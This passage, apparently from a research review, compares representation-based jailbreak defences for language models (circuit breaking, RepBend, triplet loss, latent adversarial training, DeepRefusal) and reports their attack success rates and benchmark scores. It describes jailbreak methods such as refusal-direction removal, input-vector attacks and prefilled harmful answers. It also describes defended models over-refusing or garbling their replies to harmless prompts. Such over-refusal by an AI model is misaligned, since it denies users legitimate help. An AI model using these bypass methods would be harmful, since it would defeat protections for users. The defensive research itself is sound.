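The benign term offers limited protection because its coefficient is also 0.5. If training moved harmful representations by 1,000 units and benign ones by 900, the two terms would add up to 450 − 500 = −50. This is below their starting value of zero, so the two terms on their own would favor the change despite the damage to benign representations. The KL term penalizes such damage when it changes the model's output on safe text, but its weight has to be tuned. In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, removing the KL term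 made over-refusal worse, and giving it a large weight let more harmful answers through.

Yousefpour and colleagues control the divergence by stopping early. They tried 150, 300, 450 and 600 steps, and settled on 300 for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B. They also tried five values for each of α, β and γ (125 possible combinations), and they acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to these choices. A developer with a new model can't assume that the same stopping point will work. Simko and colleagues make the same criticism and use a margin to address it.

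### Two triplets and a shared average

The general triplet loss is max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m), where d is a distance and m is the margin. Simko and colleagues use one triplet loss for harmful samples and another for benign samples, and both refer to the same point. Let c be the average of the new harmful representations h′ in the current batch. Then

L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + 1500),

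L_benign = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, c) + 500),

L = 0.5 L_benign + 0.4 L_harmful + 0.9 KL,

with the two triplet losses averaged over the batch. In each triplet loss, the first distance is to the anchor's positive and the second to its negative.

Take a harmful sample that starts 400 units from the average. The distances here are invented, but the margin is the real one.

| Stage | Distance to c | Distance to old position | With the margin | Loss |
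|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 0 | 400 − 0 + 1500 = 1900 | 1900 |
| Partway through | 400 | 900 | 400 − 900 + 1500 = 1000 | 1000 |
| Near the end | 100 | 1700 | 100 − 1700 + 1500 = −100 | 0 |

At the last stage the sample stops contributing to the harmful loss, whereas RepBend's loss would still fall if the sample moved from 1,700 units to 17,000. Simko and colleagues can therefore choose the number of training steps without the distances growing indefinitely.

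Gathering the harmful samples together does not bring the loss to zero unless the whole group also moves away from where it began. If every sample moved to the old average, this one would be 0 units from c and 400 from its old position, so its loss would still be 0 − 400 + 1500 = 1100. But if training shifted all the harmful samples together by 1,900 units without changing their arrangement, this sample's loss would be 400 − 1900 + 1500 = 0. Gathering therefore lowers the loss but isn't required, because a greater distance from the old position can make up for a looser cluster.

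The benign loss depends on both how far a benign representation has drifted and how far it is from the harmful average, so it can allow some drift. Suppose a benign sample starts 300 units from the harmful average. Its loss is 0 − 300 + 500 = 200, even though its representation hasn't moved, because the harmful average is too close. Later, when the average is 1,800 units away and the benign representation has drifted by 50, the sum is 50 − 1800 + 500 = −1250, so the loss is zero. At that distance from the average, the representation could drift by up to 1,300 units before the loss became positive. Under circuit breaking, any drift would add to the loss.

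The KL term therefore does most to keep the benign behaviour steady. Suppose the frozen copy gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. If the trained copy gives the same probabilities, the KL term is zero, however far the hidden representation has moved. If the trained copy gives each token 50%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. This fits what Simko and colleagues want from benign samples, whose representations they say need not match exactly as long as the most likely outputs do. Once both triplet losses have reached zero, only the KL term still trains the model.

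The paper gives two versions of the benign loss. The main text uses the distance from a new harmful representation, h′, to the average c, while the training algorithm uses the distance from the new benign representation, b′, as in the formula above. The algorithm's version is almost certainly right. The main text's version would push harmful samples away from their own average, which is the opposite of what the harmful loss does, and it would never compare a benign sample with the harmful ones.

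### Measuring distance

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different pictures of how much a representation has changed. Doubling a vector's length moves it far in Euclidean distance, but its cosine similarity to the original stays at 1. Simko and colleagues point out that cosine similarity captures similarity of meaning in language models but ignores scale, which also matters. They use a weighted sum of the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

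The paper describes its mix of Euclidean and cosine distance as balanced, but the two have very different ranges. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, while the margins are 500 and 1,500. If balanced means equal weights without rescaling, the Euclidean part almost entirely determines the loss, and the cosine part could change the harmful sum in the table by no more than a unit or two.

The effect of such a margin also depends on how long a model's vectors are. If one model's vectors were half as long as another's, a margin of 1,500 would be twice as large relative to them. Simko and colleagues used the same settings for Mistral 7B as for Llama 3 8B. Mistral remained easier to attack, and they suggest that some models may need their own tuning. With a margin, the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment, but still has to choose the margin's size.

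Simko and colleagues follow RepBend in their choice of layers, collecting harmful representations from layers 20 to 31. For RepBend, Yousefpour and colleagues expected the middle and later layers to matter most for producing an answer. They compared early, middle and late layers and got the best protection by pushing away harmful representations at layer 20 and above, although preserving the model's general abilities there took more tuning. RepBend's benign term covers every layer.

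### One training step

The losses come together in a short loop.

1. Draw a batch of benign samples and a batch of harmful ones.
2. Run both batches through the frozen copy and record the old representations, b and h.
3. Run them through the trained copy and record the new ones, b′ and h′.
4. Average the new harmful representations to get c.
5. Compute the harmful and benign triplet losses and, on the benign samples, the KL term.
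6. Add the three with their weights, and adjust the LoRA correction to lower the total.

Simko and colleagues repeat this 1,100 times with a batch size of 16. The average c changes at every step because the batch is different and the trained copy has changed. The harmful samples therefore move towards the current positions of the others in their batch rather than a fixed point, and the group's position emerges during training. The frozen copy serves only as a reference, and the developer can discard it afterwards.

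The harmful samples in this loop come directly from the training data. A second version of the method generates some of them by attacking the model during training, to provide harder examples.

### Four properties

Simko and colleagues designed the loss to encourage four properties in the new representations. They compare the three methods by which of these properties each method's loss encourages.

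| Property | Circuit breaking | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benign representations stay similar to the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New harmful representations differ from the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New harmful representations differ from new benign ones | No | No | Yes |
| New harmful representations resemble one another | No | Yes | Yes |

Benign representations should change little so that the model remains useful. Harmful ones should move away from their old positions because those positions still lead to harmful answers if the rest of the space keeps its structure. Separating harmful from benign representations lets the model treat them differently. Making harmful representations alike should stop the model from tailoring a detailed answer to each request and make a uniform reply, such as a refusal or warning, more likely.

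A "no" in the table means the loss has no term for the property, but the property may still appear as a side effect. Yousefpour and colleagues measured the representations of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in Llama 3 8B before and after RepBend. The average distance between the two groups grew, especially in the later layers, although RepBend's loss has no term that compares them. Moving one group a long way while holding the other in place will often separate them. But the harmful group could also end up closer to some of the benign samples, and only the triplet loss penalises that directly.

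### Are the older losses special cases?

Simko and colleagues claim that circuit breaking and RepBend are both simplified special cases of their triplet loss. For circuit breaking this holds up well. To recover its harmful part, set the distance to the positive to zero, use cosine distance for the negative, and choose a margin of 1:

max(0, 0 − (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 1) = max(0, cos(h, h′)).

The benign part reduces to ‖b′ − b‖ when the distance to the negative and the margin are zero and the distance to the positive is Euclidean. This matches the algorithm that Zou and colleagues published. Simko and colleagues square this term when they introduce circuit breaking, and their proof uses a benign margin of 1 where their summary table has 0. Neither slip invalidates the result, because the original term has no square and a benign margin of 1 would only add a constant, which doesn't affect training.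 The derivation leaves out only one feature of circuit breaking, the schedule of changing weights.

Simko and colleagues also liken circuit breaking to the 2006 contrastive loss of Hadsell and colleagues, but they omit the square from its term for dissimilar pairs, ½ max(0, m − D)². The two losses are closely related, but because of the square, one doesn't reduce to the other. If D is cosine distance and the margin m is 1, the original term becomes ½ max(0, cos)², while circuit breaking uses max(0, cos). Both reach zero at a right angle, but the original flattens out as it gets there, so it hardly pushes the cosine down near the end, while the circuit-breaking penalty falls at a constant rate. When the cosine falls from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the circuit-breaking penalty falls by 0.1 and the original loss by only 0.015.

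The derivation of RepBend is looser. Its harmful part has no floor, while a triplet loss can never fall below zero. Simko and colleagues address this with a very large margin. If the margin is 10,000, the loss stays positive until the weighted distance from the old position exceeds the other terms by 10,000, and until then the margin is a constant that has no effect on training. A large enough margin therefore makes the floor irrelevant over a training run of limited length, but no finite margin does so indefinitely, so RepBend is better described as the limit that the triplet loss approaches as the margin grows. Reducing the margin from infinity to 1,500 stops the divergence.

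The gathering term needs another step because RepBend averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of representations, while the triplet loss measures each representation's distance from the average. Simko and colleagues treat these as equivalent. Two vectors of equal length are enough to test whether they are.

| Angle between the two vectors | Cosine between them | Cosine of each with their average |
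|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60 degrees | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 degrees | 1 | 1 |

The two measures rise together and have the same best arrangement, so both reward gathering. But they rise at different rates, so replacing one with the other changes the gathering term's weight relative to the rest of the loss. The last lines of the proof have the wrong signs on the distance terms. As written, they would reward scattered representations, and reversing the signs fixes this. The proof also omits the KL term, which the full triplet loss includes, and treats the gathered set as purely harmful, although Yousefpour and colleagues include safe answers in it.

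So apart from its schedule, circuit breaking is a special case of the triplet loss, and RepBend is nearly one. The derivation is useful because it lets Simko and colleagues switch off individual terms and see what each contributes.

### What the model writes instead

None of the three losses specifies what the model should write in response to a harmful prompt. In the triplet loss, the KL term compares outputs only on benign samples. The harmful term pushes harmful representations away from their old positions and towards one another, and any region far enough away satisfies it. Making these representations similar should make the replies similar, but the replies may be refusals or nonsense, since the loss does not favour either.

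In circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues accept this outcome from the start, since they aim to redirect harmful processes towards "incoherent or refusal representations". When the finished model does refuse, this is probably due largely to its earlier safety training, which they take care to preserve. For Llama 3, they add refusals to the samples whose representations the loss is meant to preserve. They also find it practical to remove the requests from the harmful samples and keep only the answers, so that training acts on the model's states when it is already complying. RepBend protects refusals in a similar way. Simko and colleagues list only UltraChat as their source of benign samples, so their loss does not protect refusals in this way.

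Yousefpour and colleagues observed both kinds of reply in a single RepBend model, a version of Llama 3. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the token the model would predict from it. When asked to write a deceptive email, the model refused with high confidence. When they forced it to begin with the opening words of the email, it continued with random, low-confidence tokens. The original Llama 3 wrote the email.

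Yousefpour and colleagues found garbled text in only 3 of Llama 3's 320 replies to plain harmful requests from HarmBench. They found more in Mistral, and suggest that a model with weaker safety training needs its representations moved further, which garbles more of its replies. They also suggest that attacks with access to the model's internals produce more garbled text because they push the representations further.

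Gibberish may be an acceptable response to a harmful request, because it gives the attacker nothing to use. It is much worse when the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. A person who gets a refusal knows what happened and can rephrase the question, but someone who gets half an answer followed by fragments of words may think the software is broken. Simko and colleagues list this as a limitation of their models and warn that it could cause harm in critical settings.

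When they tested the published RepBend version of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 75% for the original model. In one problem, the model had to find the total number of insects in a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs. It set up the calculation correctly, then produced a long string of repeated syllables. On the written part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model's score fell from 46% to 2%.

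In Yousefpour and colleagues' own tests, RepBend lowered Llama 3's GSM8K accuracy only from 74.5% to 73%. Simko and colleagues used different evaluation software and may have tested a slightly different version of the model. They also found no loss on GSM8K when they tested the Mistral version. RepBend therefore risks this damage but does not always cause it.

The margin may prevent this damage. Simko and colleagues trained a model with a version of their loss that had roughly the same terms as RepBend but included margins. The model scored 74% on GSM8K and 45% on the written part of TruthfulQA, about the same as a model trained with the full triplet loss. We would expect this result if unlimited distances caused the damage. However, the version with margins also differed from RepBend in using the mixed distance, different weights and more training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate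 the effect of the margin.

A more direct remedy would be to move harmful representations towards a region where the model is known to refuse. Zou and colleagues suggest aiming for a refusal direction, or for the token that ends a reply, but leave this to future work. Simko and colleagues likewise say that others should explore different positives and negatives. In their formula, a developer could replace the average c in the harmful loss with the average representation of refusals. SafeInt already does something similar by moving the representations of jailbreaks towards those of plainly harmful prompts, which safety-trained models usually refuse.

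Another possibility is to train the text and the representations together. Chua and colleagues do this by adding explicit refusals to their training. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. It uses a contrastive loss to separate safe from unsafe reasoning in the hidden states, and reinforcement learning to reward the model for what it produces. It also includes a measure of whether the hidden states and the written text agree.

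## Hard negatives and resistance to jailbreaks

A safety-trained model already refuses most plain harmful requests, so they make weak training examples. When the model reads "How do I break into my neighbour's house?", its hidden states are mostly ones that lead to a refusal. A developer wants to change the states that lead to an answer, which plain requests seldom produce. Simko and colleagues therefore argue that representations gathered from plain requests may reveal little about how the model behaves when it is dangerous.

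Their harmful samples include answers as well as prompts, and some of the prompts are jailbreaks, so the problem is milder than it would be with plain requests alone. But during training the model only reads these answers, and its internal states while reading burglary instructions may differ from its states when an attack has led it to write them.

Contrastive learning gains little from examples that are too easy. In face recognition, if the anchor is a photograph of a woman, a photograph of an unrelated old man soon lies so far from it that the triplet loss is zero, and the network learns nothing more from that example. A photograph of the woman's sister continues to produce a loss. It is a hard negative, meaning a negative that the model easily confuses with a positive. For safety training, Simko and colleagues define hard negatives as harmful representations that closely resemble benign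 ones. Existing datasets contain few such examples, so the researchers generate them by attacking the model during training.

### Generating the hard examples

The method, adversarial hard-negative mining, adds a small trainable component between two of the model's layers. The component alters the hidden states that pass through it and is trained only to make harmful answers more probable. With the component switched on, the model is in something like a jailbroken state. Simko and colleagues record the model's representations in that state and add them to the harmful samples for the triplet loss.

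The two kinds of training then alternate. As the model learns to move the attacked states away, the component becomes less effective, so Simko and colleagues keep updating it against the changed model. They periodically replace it with a new one at another randomly chosen layer, which keeps the defence from specialising in one kind of attacked state. About 30% of the harmful representations come from these attacks and 70% from the ordinary samples, or roughly 5 and 11 in a batch of 16.

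The term "hard negatives" is slightly too strong for this method. The search looks only for states from which the model gives harmful answers. These are expected to resemble the states from which it answers ordinary questions, but the search never measures how close a harmful state is to a benign one. The attacked states also serve as negatives only for benign anchors, through the harmful average, while in the harmful half of the loss they are anchors themselves.

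The search also requires a lot of computation. Training Llama 3 8B this way takes up to 12 hours on one H200, a high-end data-centre processor, and Simko and colleagues warn that the computation required may make the method impractical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Latent adversarial training

The idea of attacking hidden states during training is older than its use with a triplet loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version of it. Each of their harmful prompts has two answers, a harmful one and a refusal. An automated adversary looks for a small change δ to the prompt's hidden states h that makes the harmful answer as probable as possible:

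δ* = the δ that minimises L(h + δ, harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise L(h + δ*, refusal), so the model learns to refuse even while the adversary is pushing it towards the harmful answer. L is the same imitation loss as in supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't measure distances between representations, so the model can arrange its states in any way that produces a refusal. The triplet loss instead moves the attacked states and doesn't specify the reply.

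Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B against five attacks. Their average success rate was about 22% on the original model, 7% after further refusal training, and 2% after refusal training combined with latent attacks and attacks on the input vectors. The last model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2 7B, the combined method matched or beat an earlier defence, which generates attack text during training, on all but one measure, using less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

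### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, replace the search for an attack with a fixed operation. Their method, DeepRefusal, starts from a single refusal direction r, a vector of length 1. They choose it because adding it to the hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. During fine-tuning they delete the part of a hidden state that lies along this direction:

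h′ = h − (r · h) r.

In two dimensions, if r is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Training applies this deletion at random in about half of the layers and at about half of the token positions within those layers, so roughly a quarter of the states lose their refusal signal at each pass. The model must still refuse, and it learns to rebuild the signal from what is left. Some training examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must refuse.

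The training set is small, with 2,000 harmful samples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless prompts of the kind models tend to refuse. One run takes about 45 minutes on one A100 processor. Xie and colleagues compared the result with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack success rate on Llama 3 8B | Original | Circuit breaking | LAT | DeepRefusal |
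|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string appended | 24.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 87.1% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answer already begun | 86.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Model's own refusal direction removed | 92.5% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 0.2% |
| Original model's refusal direction removed | 92.5% | 48.0% | 87.5% | 0.4% |

The second row is the most informative, because the last three attacks closely resemble DeepRefusal's training conditions. DeepRefusal stopped nearly all requests disguised as code, even though its training included none. But on Mistral 7B the same attack still worked 73.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% with circuit breaking. On Llama 2 7B, removing the refusal direction from the finished model gave a success rate of 36.9%.

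The random deletions and the harmful openings are both necessary parts of the training. Without the deletions, the optimised string worked 50% of the time on Llama 3, and removing the refusal direction worked 78% of the time. Without the harmful openings, the optimised string worked 50% of the time, and beginning the answer for the model worked 84% of the time. Deleting the signal more than half the time added little protection and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

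DeepRefusal lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, the lowest of the methods compared. Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breaking cut Llama 3's GSM8K accuracy to 42.84%. That figure is probably a copying error, because their GSM8K and MMLU scores for circuit breaking are the same for Llama 3 and Mistral to two decimal places. Simko and colleagues measured 75.44% on GSM8K for Llama 3 with circuit breaking.

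### The triplet loss under attack

Simko and colleagues ran three attacks on Llama 3 8B. One changes the input vectors directly. The other two search for a string of text to append, and the second of these is considerably stronger. They tested the input-vector attack on 41 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and the stronger text attack on 80. The table gives the share of behaviours for which each judge counted the attack as a success.

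| Defence | Input vectors, HarmBench judge | Input vectors, StrongREJECT | Stronger text attack, HarmBench judge | Stronger text attack, StrongREJECT | Weaker text attack, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.24% | 52.50% | 40.00% | 31.25% |
| Circuit breaking | 90.24% | 29.27% | 13.75% | 3.75% | 2.86% |
| RepBend | 73.17% | 39.02% | 11.25% | 6.25% | 2.86% |
| Triplet loss | 65.85% | 12.20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
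| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 75.61% | 4.88% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 0% |

The paper's introduction summarises these results as a fall from 29% to 5% for attacks on the input vectors and from 14% to 0% for the stronger text attack. Both starting points are the rates for circuit breaking, although the sentence reads as if they were for the undefended model. The first comparison uses StrongREJECT and the second uses the HarmBench judge. The end points also come from different models, because the 5% required hard negatives and the 0% was achieved without them. If the paper had used the HarmBench judge for both comparisons, the first fall would have been from 90% to 76%, or to 66% without hard negatives. If it had used StrongREJECT for both, the second would have been from 3.75% to 0%, a difference of three behaviours.

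The triplet loss still outperforms circuit breaking under either judge. It is much less clear whether hard negatives improve it further, because the two judges rank the versions with and without them in opposite order. For attacks on the input vectors, StrongREJECT scores 12 out of 41 as successful against circuit breaking, 5 against the triplet loss and 2 against the triplet loss with hard negatives. With the HarmBench judge, the counts are 37, 27 and 31. Under StrongREJECT, the drop from 12 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from 5 to 2 could easily be, since a gap at least that large would appear more than 40% of the time if the two versions were equally robust.

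StrongREJECT is probably more accurate than the HarmBench judge for this attack, because the attack forces a compliant opening and the judge seems to overrate such openings. StrongREJECT's average harmfulness scores, which don't depend on a cut-off for success, give the same ranking. On a scale from 0 to 100, they are 30.6 for circuit breaking, 14.6 for the triplet loss and 8.7 with hard negatives.

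But StrongREJECT also makes mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues used a GPT-4o version and, after reading answers by hand, estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false positives. In the paper on *AnchorRep*, a later defence in the same family, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) describe a kind of answer that causes such errors. Their defended models often wrote fluent replies that discussed the subject of a harmful request but contained nothing usable, such as a description of an invented device, so the team checked every apparent jailbreak of a defended model by hand.

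### What zero out of 80 can rule out

A rate of 0% in a test of 80 behaviours does not mean that the attack never works. If the true success rate is p, and the behaviours are a fair sample, the chance of seeing no success at all is

(1 − p)⁸⁰.

If the attack's true success rate against a model were 1%, it would still have a 45% chance of failing on all 80 requests. Zero successes out of 80 therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only a true rate above roughly 3.7%. Circuit breaking, with 11 successes out of 80, is clearly worse than that. The version with hard negatives had 3 successes. If the attack succeeded three times in total against two equally robust models, all three successes would be against the same model about a quarter of the time. The results of the stronger text attack are therefore not good evidence that hard negatives do harm.

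The paper again states that the weaker text attack was tested on 80 behaviours, but the rates of 2.86% and 1.43% reported for some defences correspond to 2 and 1 out of 70. If the triplet models were also tested on 70, their 0% rules out a true rate above about 4.2%.

These limits apply only to the same attack with the same settings. Simko and colleagues ran each text attack once per behaviour, partly because one run of the stronger attack takes two GPU-hours. They acknowledge that the attacks might succeed more often with more attempts or other settings.

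The results of the attack on the input vectors depend heavily on its settings. The figures above count a behaviour as broken if any of six configurations broke it. Averaged over the six, the StrongREJECT success rate is 53.3% for the original model, 8.5% for RepBend, 6.9% for circuit breaking, 2.4% for the triplet loss and 0.5% with hard negatives. (The paper's main text appears to swap these averages with the average harmfulness scores. The detailed results match the order in the appendix, but imply about 0.8% for the last figure.) Whether RepBend or circuit breaking looks stronger also depends on the configuration. One configuration succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breaking, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breaking.

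Under the HarmBench judge, RepBend, the triplet loss and the triplet loss with hard negatives perform about equally well, with averages between 23.8% and 24.5%.

### Which terms do the work

Simko and colleagues also trained versions of their model with parts of the loss removed. The first version below resembles circuit breaking, and the second resembles RepBend with a margin.

| Version | Input vectors, StrongREJECT | Input vectors, HarmBench judge | Weaker text attack, HarmBench judge |
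|---|---|---|---|
| Push harmful samples away | 9 of 41 | 38 of 41 | 5 of 70 |
| Also gather them together | 3 of 41 | 32 of 41 | 1 of 70 |
| Also separate them from benign samples (full loss) | 5 of 41 | 27 of 41 | 0 of 70 |
| Full loss with hard negatives | 2 of 41 | 31 of 41 | 0 of 70 |

Gathering the harmful samples improves every column. The separating term, the main difference between the triplet loss and its predecessors, has mixed effects, with two more successful attacks under one judge, five fewer under the other, and one fewer for the text attack. Simko and colleagues conclude that the separating term is important, but these differences are too small to establish this. The second version also did much better than the published RepBend model, which had 16 successful attacks under StrongREJECT, though the two differ in more than the margin.

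### General ability

A model that answered every prompt with gibberish would resist every attack, so robustness figures mean little without a test of ordinary ability.

| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA, written | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 64% | 58% | 46% | 36% |
| Circuit breaking | 75% | 64% | 57% | 48% | 37% |
| RepBend | 49% | 60% | 61% | 2% | 41% |
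| Triplet loss | 74% | 64% | 60% | 46% | 41% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 75% | 63% | 61% | 45% | 43% |

RepBend did very badly on GSM8K and the written part of TruthfulQA, where the model has to compose an answer. Yet it scored higher than the original model on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage because a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still assign the highest probability to the right option. The best evidence in the table that the triplet models remained usable is that they stayed within two percentage points of the original on both written tests.

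Simko and colleagues suggest that scores on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA rose because a model that rejects harmful content also rejects false content. They did not test this explanation. None of these benchmarks measures whether the model still answers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Translations and random capitals

A defence built on representations ought to survive a change of wording or language, since that is the main argument for working on representations in the first place. To test this, Simko and colleagues took 159 HarmBench behaviours with harmful answers and translated them into Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Ukrainian. They also made versions with random capital letters. Then they compared how far training had moved each altered version with how far it had moved the original:

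ratio = d(new altered, old altered) / d(new original, old original).

If training moved a plain English sample by 1,500 units and its Ukrainian translation by 1,200, the ratio is 0.8. The final score is the smallest ratio among all the altered versions of each behaviour, averaged over behaviours. A score near 1 means training moved even the least affected versions about as far as the originals. A score near 0 means some versions barely moved and might still lead to harmful answers.

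With Euclidean distance, the average was 0.63 for circuit breaking, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for both triplet models. With cosine distance, it was 0.49 for circuit breaking, 0.64 for RepBend, 0.66 for the triplet model without hard negatives and 0.70 for the one with them. Ukrainian was the hardest of the five languages for every defence. On random capitals, circuit breaking reached only 0.76 with Euclidean distance, while the other defences reached at least 0.90.

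The ratio measures movement, which doesn't guarantee a safe reply. A defence that shifted every text by the same amount, harmful or not, would score a perfect 1. Simko and colleagues do not report how often the models answered the translated requests. Counting harmful answers gives more direct evidence that a defence carries over to other languages. Xie and colleagues did this for DeepRefusal, using 440 harmful prompts in each of five languages: Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. Before DeepRefusal training, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to between 20% and 29% of the prompts, depending on the language. Afterwards, it did so for less than 1%. Mistral's rate in French fell from 57% to 5%.

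### Weaker results on Mistral

The triplet loss helped Mistral 7B much less than Llama 3. Simko and colleagues trained Mistral with the same settings and attacked its input vectors. By StrongREJECT's scoring, the attacks succeeded 38 times out of 41 against the original model, 17 times against circuit breaking and 14 times against the triplet loss. By the HarmBench judge's scoring, the counts were 41, 35 and 40, so the triplet loss did worse than circuit breaking and barely better than no defence. Mistral kept its general abilities, with GSM8K and MMLU scores within half a percentage point of the original model's.

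Besides the untuned settings, Mistral's weaker safety training may be to blame. A model that seldom refused to begin with is less likely to refuse once further training has disrupted its harmful answers.

### Tests by other researchers

Most independent tests have looked at circuit breaking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences with its own experiments, found that circuit breaking substantially lowered the success of most attacks on Llama 3 8B, though not always to zero. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that attacks spread over several turns of conversation remain highly effective against circuit breaking.

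Open models are harder to defend because anyone can download and alter them. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested defended versions of Llama 3 8B against an attacker who has the model's weights and adapts to the defence. The best of the trained defences it compared still had a worst-case attack success rate of 58%.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested the triplet loss, circuit breaking and RepBend on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 2,000 attack prompts, nearly all of them prepared on other models. Against the triplet loss, prompts from other models succeeded 0.1% of the time on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Mistral. These results support the claim that the triplet loss is robust to text attacks. They also add evidence for Mistral, where Simko and colleagues report only attacks on the input vectors.

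The same tests showed serious damage to ordinary use. Wertheizer and colleagues counted how often each model replied with garbled text to harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful requests.

| Garbled replies to harmless prompts | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 77.1% | 22.1% |
| RepBend | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| Triplet loss | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| AnchorRep | 0% | 0% |

Wertheizer and colleagues tested rivals to their own method with a measure they had introduced themselves, so these figures need confirmation. AnchorRep's clean result is at least plausible, because its loss pulls harmful representations towards a specific target, the refusal direction, while pushing them away from their positions in another model. Like the other defences of this kind, it remains vulnerable to attacks on the input vectors.

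Wertheizer and colleagues also report that the triplet loss lowered Mistral's MMLU score by 32 points. That would take the model from about 59% to about 27%, close to the 25% it could get by guessing. Simko and colleagues found no drop on the same test, so the two results can hardly describe the same trained model. The most likely explanation seems to be that the two groups trained or ran the model differently.

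The two groups rank the defences in opposite order on Llama 3, but these results are easier to reconcile because the groups used different prompts. On school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, Simko and colleagues found that RepBend garbled Llama 3's answers and the triplet loss did not. Wertheizer and colleagues used harmless prompts that look harmful, whose representations a defence is most likely to move by mistake. Standard benchmarks can miss this damage. Llama 3 with circuit breaking garbled more than three quarters of its replies to these harmless prompts, yet its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18.

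## Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it refuse some harmless ones, even without contrastive training. Three papers from 2026 trace this to a similarity between harmful training prompts and harmless ones. They look for it in different places: the model's gradients, its hidden states and the wording of the training data.

### Similar gradients

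All prompts pass through the same parameters, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. The size of the effect depends on gradients. The gradient of an output lists how much that output would change if each parameter moved slightly. When two prompts have similar gradients, a training step that makes refusal more likely for one tends to do the same for the other. Lu and colleagues express this with a formula from the study of learning dynamics, which asks how training on one example changes a model's other predictions:

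Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

Here x is the training prompt, y its wanted answer, x′ some other prompt and η the size of the training step. G describes how the loss depends on the model's raw scores for the next token. K, the product of the two prompts' gradients, measures how strongly a change carries over from x to x′. A converts the new scores into log probabilities. The short form is

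ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

so training on x makes the answer y more likely for x′ in proportion to the similarity of their gradients.

A toy model with two parameters shows how refusal can spread to the harmless question "How to kill a Python process". The first parameter adds to the refusal score of any prompt containing "how to kill", and the second adds to the score of any prompt about hurting a person. The gradient of the score is therefore (1, 1) for "How to kill my neighbour", (1, 0) for the Python question and (0, 0) for a bread recipe. A training step that teaches the model to refuse the neighbour question raises both parameters by 0.1. The refusal score rises by 0.2 for the neighbour question, by 0.1 for the Python question and not at all for the recipe.

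Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals. As training went on, refusals of harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts rose together. They also tracked the probability of refusal by adding up the probabilities the model gave to a list of standard refusal phrases. This measure can reveal a growing tendency to refuse while the model still answers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose sharply for harmful, pseudo-harmful and ordinary prompts. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of refusal reached about 10% for part of the training. In the two larger models, that probability barely moved.

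Refusal rates that rise together could just mean that the model is becoming more cautious about everything, so Lu and colleagues measured K itself, using 25 harmful, 25 pseudo-harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts was high throughout refusal training and changed little. They conclude that the model acquires this similarity in pretraining and that ordinary refusal training doesn't remove it.

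The measurement supports this only in part. The harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts both came from XSTest and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, so a shared style may explain some of the similarity. Computing all of K would take too much memory, so the researchers approximated it for the most likely first tokens of the answer, using a subset of the parameters. They also report only the overall size of K, which can't be negative, so it indicates how strongly two prompts are linked but not whether training on one makes refusal of the other more or less likely.

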